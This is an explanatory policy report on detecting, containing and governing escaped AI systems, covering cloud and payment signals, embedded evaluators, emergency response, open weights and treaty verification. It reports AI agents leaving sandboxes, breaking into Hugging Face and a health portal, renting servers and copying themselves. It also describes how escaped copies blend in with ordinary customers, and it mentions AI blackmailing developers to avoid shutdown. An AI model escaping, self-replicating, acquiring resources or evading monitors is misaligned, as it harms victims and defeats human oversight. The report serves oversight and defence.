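When an escaped system rents a server, the cloud company holds records of its identity, payments and usage. Dozens of new accounts that share a payment card and run the same set-up around the clock would be worth investigating.

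One copy on one chip is much harder to spot, because it looks much like a student running a published model. The cloud company normally does not read its customers' files, and most customers would object if it did. If an agent takes over a legitimate customer's server, the customer is more likely to notice than the company, for example from a large bill.

Banks and payment companies could look for connections between accounts, such as shared devices or many payments to the same few cloud companies. In the growing population described earlier, the copies would together take in more than $800,000 a month after a year, but each account might look like a modest freelancer's. A single bank may see only a small share of the connections.

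Online services also hold useful records. The failed sign-ups and payment attempts that Mythos 5 made before it got an email account would have left an unusual trail. But the services' owners have no way of knowing that a failed sign-up came from an AI agent, and people often fail sign-ups too.

### Reports of incidents

Victims' reports can reveal crossings that the developer missed, as Hugging Face's report did in July. But the organisations that Anthropic contacted about its break-ins had not noticed them, so a system that depends on victims will miss many cases.

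The legal duties to report in Europe and some American states apply mostly to developers, who must first discover the incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count is an allegation, but if it is even roughly right, the well-known cases don't show how often controls fail.

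In October, more than 400 scientists called for developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure to an international body and eventually to the public, as BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reported. AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign. He argued that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering errors and did not show an existential threat, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. Even if he is right, a shared record would be useful because engineers learn from failures elsewhere. It would also help replace the guess of ten real cases in a million with an actual rate.

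### Embedded evaluators

Much of the evidence is private, so outsiders need access to developers' internal information to detect a crossing. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's staff, data and unreleased models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

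More than 100 researchers and other experts set out what would make such evaluations credible in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and be open about their methods, findings and access. They also want each AI company to admit several organisations with different expertise. They say companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. A fixed fee from the company would be compatible with these conditions.

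Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fail one of them. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

Editorial control proved harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said the sources' account did not describe all of its discussions,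 and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

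| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto on findings; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological section of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
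| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and several of the topics they cover are useful. For instance, Apollo Research will examine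 whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning if it planned to subvert its developers. But none of the four projects measures how fast AI is accelerating OpenAI's research, so they would do little to detect whether a red line on self-improvement had been crossed.

Critics also question how independent the evaluators can be. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces staff moves between evaluators, AI companies and charities, and argues that many of these organisations grew with money from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network concerned with existential risk. METR discloses that free computing credit and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that assessors and staff will probably have met before because of the expertise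 required.

Shared careers seem less of a problem than a company's power to choose and dismiss its evaluator. The company can replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one, or agree only to tests it expects to pass. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators lack bargaining power and that laws should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

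### Finding a system already at large

If detection inside the company fails, responders have to find the system on other people's machines, stop it spreading and remove every copy. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research covers this stage, because most work on loss of control concerns prevention. Gruetzemacher proposes a framework that covers containment, neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure so that an escape does less damage.

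Governments could adapt their existing plans for other fast-moving emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the American government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. It drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and loss of control was one of its three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, also recommended stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design.

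Responders first have to work out who or what is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. A government that mistook an escaped agent for a foreign state's weapon might retaliate against the wrong country. Attributing the July attack took about a week, even though the agents had been running at their own developer.

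Responders' options depend on where the weights are. If the agent only calls a model on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it by closing the account. If it has its own copy of the weights, cloud companies need to look for the same payment details, software or network addresses across their customers, and act at about the same time, because any surviving copy can start again. Owners of affected machines must also replace passwords and keys, as the leftover key at OpenAI showed.

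A paper by Vermeer, also at RAND, considers what the United States could do if all of this fails. It assesses technical measures with global reach that the country could in theory take alone and at short notice. The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes the options, which include shutting down parts of the internet and releasing a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the rogue system. Another is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a wide area.

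Vermeer found significant limitations and risks in every option. A hunter-killer AI would probably have to spread through other people's computers without permission, the behaviour the red lines are meant to prevent. An internet shutdown would cut off hospitals and emergency services along with the rogue system, and copies could keep running offline. An electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics that people would need for the recovery. These options are far too destructive to use against a few hundred copies on rented servers, which makes ordinary takedowns more important.

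The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually. It ranks incidents on a scale, and at the fifth level corrective measures no longer work. A gradual start would give responders time to act if someone recognises the early signs. The *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* review cautions that the most severe incidents might be impossible to detect, trace to a source or recover from after release, so it treats monitoring as necessary but insufficient.

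### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights removes several of these signals. The developer has no logs of what other people's copies do and no account to close. Finding the weights on a server doesn't show that a copy has escaped, because thousands of people may be running the same model lawfully. Responders would have to identify an escaped copy by its behaviour, such as attacks on other machines or suspicious payments.

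A developer also cannot take a published model back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce child sexual abuse material. People discovered this after its release, and the model still circulates widely even though its original distributor withdrew it. The same article criticises the Chinese developer DeepSeek for publishing the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests.

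Supporters of open weights reply that closed models can also be breached and misused, as 235 companies argued in a July 2026 letter led by Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The summer's break-ins support that point, since closed models carried them out. Open models also have an advantage for detection, because independent researchers can test them for as long as they like without the developer's permission. But those tests can prevent an escape only if they happen before publication, when outsiders still need the developer to give them access, as they do with a closed model.

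## Could states agree on such lines and check compliance?

By early December 2026, states had not agreed on any binding red line for AI systems that copy themselves, gather resources or improve themselves. Leaders had signed declarations, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had begun to talk. Whether this leads to an agreement depends on what those two countries will accept and whether each could tell if the other was cheating.

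### What leaders asked for in the autumn

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on what AI may never do. He addressed the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also gave an unusually concrete test, that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers so that they don't turn it off. By that test, the OpenAI agents that left their sandbox in July would already be too powerful.

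Two weeks later a group of leaders published a joint statement, which appears in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister signed, as did the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The Dutch government published the statement a day later, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Other leaders can still join, so the number may have grown. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not on the list in September.

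The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last of these functions comes closest to a red line, but crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a halt, and the leaders name no threshold. OpenAI's November proposal for common thresholds would give such an institution something to measure.

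In November, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". France joined this time, along with Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut their systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how signatories would enforce these promises, and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

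The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used stronger language on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the dangerous tipping point. He was relying on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which said that RSI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" but that it remained highly uncertain, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported.

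Burnham's line is that humans must always keep control of AI. This is one of four guardrails on which he wants agreement, along with openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of the four specifies an act that an AI system must never perform or an ability that it must not have. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. All six powers missing from the September statement belong to the G20, so this forum could reach the governments that matter most. But the summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait until then.

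### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

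The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns weapons and would not stop an AI system from copying itself or building a successor.

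Officials had planned a separate session for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is not clear whether it took place. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent had expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

The Chinese side appears to have wanted something closer to a red line. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that people involved in the Chinese negotiations wanted to settle which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

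American analysts disagree about what should trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents.

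Official American statements leave room for shared testing and alerts but very little for a binding limit. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent called AI a race in which "we must stay ahead".

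Chinese officials sound more willing to accept international rules. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role in a fair system of global AI governance, and that China was ready to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026)). Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The 2024 Chinese safety framework and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessment are more specific than Xi was. Both cover self-replication, and the assessment also covers uncontrolled AI research. But Chinese officials did not offer to accept foreign inspectors in any of these statements, which would commit China to much more than naming a danger does.

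### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. They have not done so, and in practice they can no longer meet that deadline. Burnham's compact is planned for eleven months after it, and the September leaders have asked states only to explore a new institution. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

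The countries behind the September statement could still form a group of willing states and start treaty talks, which was the organisers' more modest hope. If talks began in the last weeks of December, the campaign could claim partial success, but without the United States or China the group would have little influence over the companies closest to crossing the red lines.

### A treaty built on computing power

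The most complete treaty design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

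The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, and would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22. The ban's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk, so it would stop every leading developer from training its next flagship model.

It would also ban some research, including research into more efficient training, because companies could otherwise soon make large advances without exceeding the limit. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. After three years, a run at the limit would achieve what had required 2.7 × 10^25 calculations when the treaty began.

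Inspectors would check compliance with the training limit by tracking AI chips. Countries would declare where their chips are, gather larger groups of them into monitored sites, and let inspectors verify what the chips are doing. These rules would apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used data-centre chips.

Inspectors could leave a group of 16 chips alone because it would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, or 6.4 × 10^15 for the group. But a cheat who linked 50 hidden groups without losing any speed could reach 10^24 in about 36 days. Linking scattered chips is difficult, but to rule this out, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the chips, including those outside large data centres.

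Research is harder to monitor than chips because a few people can develop a better training method on ordinary computers. MIRI's design therefore relies on whistleblowers, member states' intelligence services and interviews with researchers. These methods might expose a large programme, but five people who trusted one another could probably keep their work secret.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. Its limit on future training would also have little effect on replication by existing models, because developers cannot recall weights they have already published.

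Tracking chips would also require a large change in American policy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Under the treaty, China would have to declare every chip it holds, including any that reached it in breach of these restrictions. The US government was investigating alleged chip smuggling at the time, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China would be unlikely to declare all its chips unless Washington promised not to use the information to tighten the restrictions.

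### Narrower thresholds with outside evaluators

Many governments would find it easier to accept a threshold for a particular danger than MIRI's limit on model size. Three civil society groups requested such a threshold for recursive self-improvement in September. MIRI's agreement would forbid a company from training a model ten times larger than the limit. Under a common threshold, evaluators would assess how much of the research AI already directs and whether people could stop it, and the company could train the model if they were satisfied.

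This approach would preserve far more useful work and address self-improvement more directly than a limit on computing power would. An evaluator inside a company can ask whether people or an AI system chose the last ten experiments, which a chip inspector could not learn from the hardware.

Access for testers is the main difficulty, even between allies. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that until 11 October the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests. It is hard to imagine the same administration letting Chinese testers into OpenAI or Anthropic soon. China would have similar worries about American testers at DeepSeek.

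The two countries could instead agree on the same tests and have each government's evaluators examine its own companies. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods could be a first step. However, each side would have to trust the other's government, which might be running a secret project itself. Evaluators can examine only the companies they know about, whereas a register of chips might reveal an undeclared data centre. A serious agreement on self-improvement would probably need both the tests and the register.

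### Could anyone see a violation from outside?

Supporters of AI red lines often point out that countries have agreed to ban terrible things before. Such agreements are much easier to police when other countries can detect violations themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, partly in plants that appeared to be civilian. From outside, a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. Defectors revealed the scale of the programme only after it had been running for well over a decade.

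Nuclear weapons are easier to monitor because a country needs uranium or plutonium to make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspectors who account for these materials. Instruments in other countries can also detect the shock from a test explosion. Iraq still hid a weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, because inspectors were visiting only the sites it had declared. Inspectors later sought wider access, including to undeclared sites.

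The norm against human cloning has survived without an international inspectorate. A 2005 UN declaration calls on states to prohibit cloning but is not binding, although many countries have their own laws against it. A clinic could probably clone a person without any other country noticing, yet nobody is known to have done so. Cloning brings little profit or military advantage, and a scientist who managed it would probably want the credit. This precedent fits recursive self-improvement poorly because a company or government could gain enormously from it and would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

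| Red line | What other countries could see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Escaped copies on machines in their territory | A model that can copy itself but has only done so in a closed laboratory |
| Resource acquisition | Break-ins, new accounts and payments that affect their own people | An agent that takes extra computing time from its own developer |
| Self-improvement | Chip purchases, new data centres and a faster run of new models | What the chips are calculating, and whether people direct the research |

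States could enforce a ban on agents spreading without permission much more easily than a ban on building agents that can spread, though only after an agent had escaped. Escaped agents would soon reach computers in other countries, so other states could detect a violation, as they can with a nuclear test. A ban on the capability would be hard to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention, because agents use the same skills to run ordinary software and nobody outside the laboratory sees the tests.

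Even if a state detected an escaped AI agent, it could mistake the escape for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an agent inside the other's infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. A channel for reporting incidents would help if the government responsible warned the other early. But OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government might have had nothing to report for the first few days.

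Resource acquisition is visible when an agent takes something from outsiders. For example, VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agent took extra computing time inside the company, foreign governments would not know, and perhaps would not need to. An international rule could reasonably cover only acts that harm people in other countries and leave internal permissions to national law.

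Self-improvement is the hardest to detect, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a successor. Counting chips would make the task more like nuclear inspection, since inspectors would be tracking a scarce physical ingredient. However, a company can switch chips from serving customers to research by running different software, whereas uranium for power stations needs a lot of further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, and inspectors can look for that processing.

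### Cheating, lost benefits and concentrated power

A government that signs an AI treaty risks its rival signing too and continuing the banned work in secret. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's report on the incident channel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks harder. If a secret lead in AI brought lasting military superiority, even a small chance of being deceived might deter either country from signing.

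The usual reply is that inspectors don't need to catch every violation if they catch the large ones in time. If inspectors and intelligence services had a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden project, a two-year project would stay hidden only about 8 per cent of the time, but a three-month project would stay hidden 73 per cent of the time. The reply is fairly convincing as long as dangerous AI requires huge data centres and years of work. It gets weaker each time someone finds a faster method, which is a good reason for MIRI to include research in its proposed ban and for governments to set up inspections early.

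Trump's worry about destroying "trillions of dollars of value" is a fair objection to a treaty as broad as MIRI's. Halting the training of better models could delay scientific discoveries and new medicines, and people could die waiting for treatment. Supporters reply that today's models would remain available, that companies have barely begun to use them well, and that countries could resume development once it was safe. This reply is more persuasive the more likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at one in five could accept a ten-year delay that someone who puts it at one in a million would reject. The objection is much weaker against a ban on unauthorised copying, since hardly any useful product needs an agent to install itself on a stranger's computer.

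Strict enforcement would also give a great deal of power to whoever controls the chip register and approves research. They could use it to favour their own companies, spy on rivals or keep poorer countries dependent. The September leaders asked that oversight not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. China insists on a central role for the UN, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's coalition led by two countries.

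Supporters can answer that power over AI is already concentrated. Türk told the Human Rights Council that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over it, and those men answer mainly to their own boards and investors. An international body would at least have published rules, and member states could limit its powers. But MIRI's proposed body could send inspectors into companies' laboratories, a power no chief executive has over a rival. An institution that only counted chips, ran agreed tests and reported when a line was crossed would be harder to abuse, but it would have to rely on governments to stop the company responsible, including governments that want that company to win the race.
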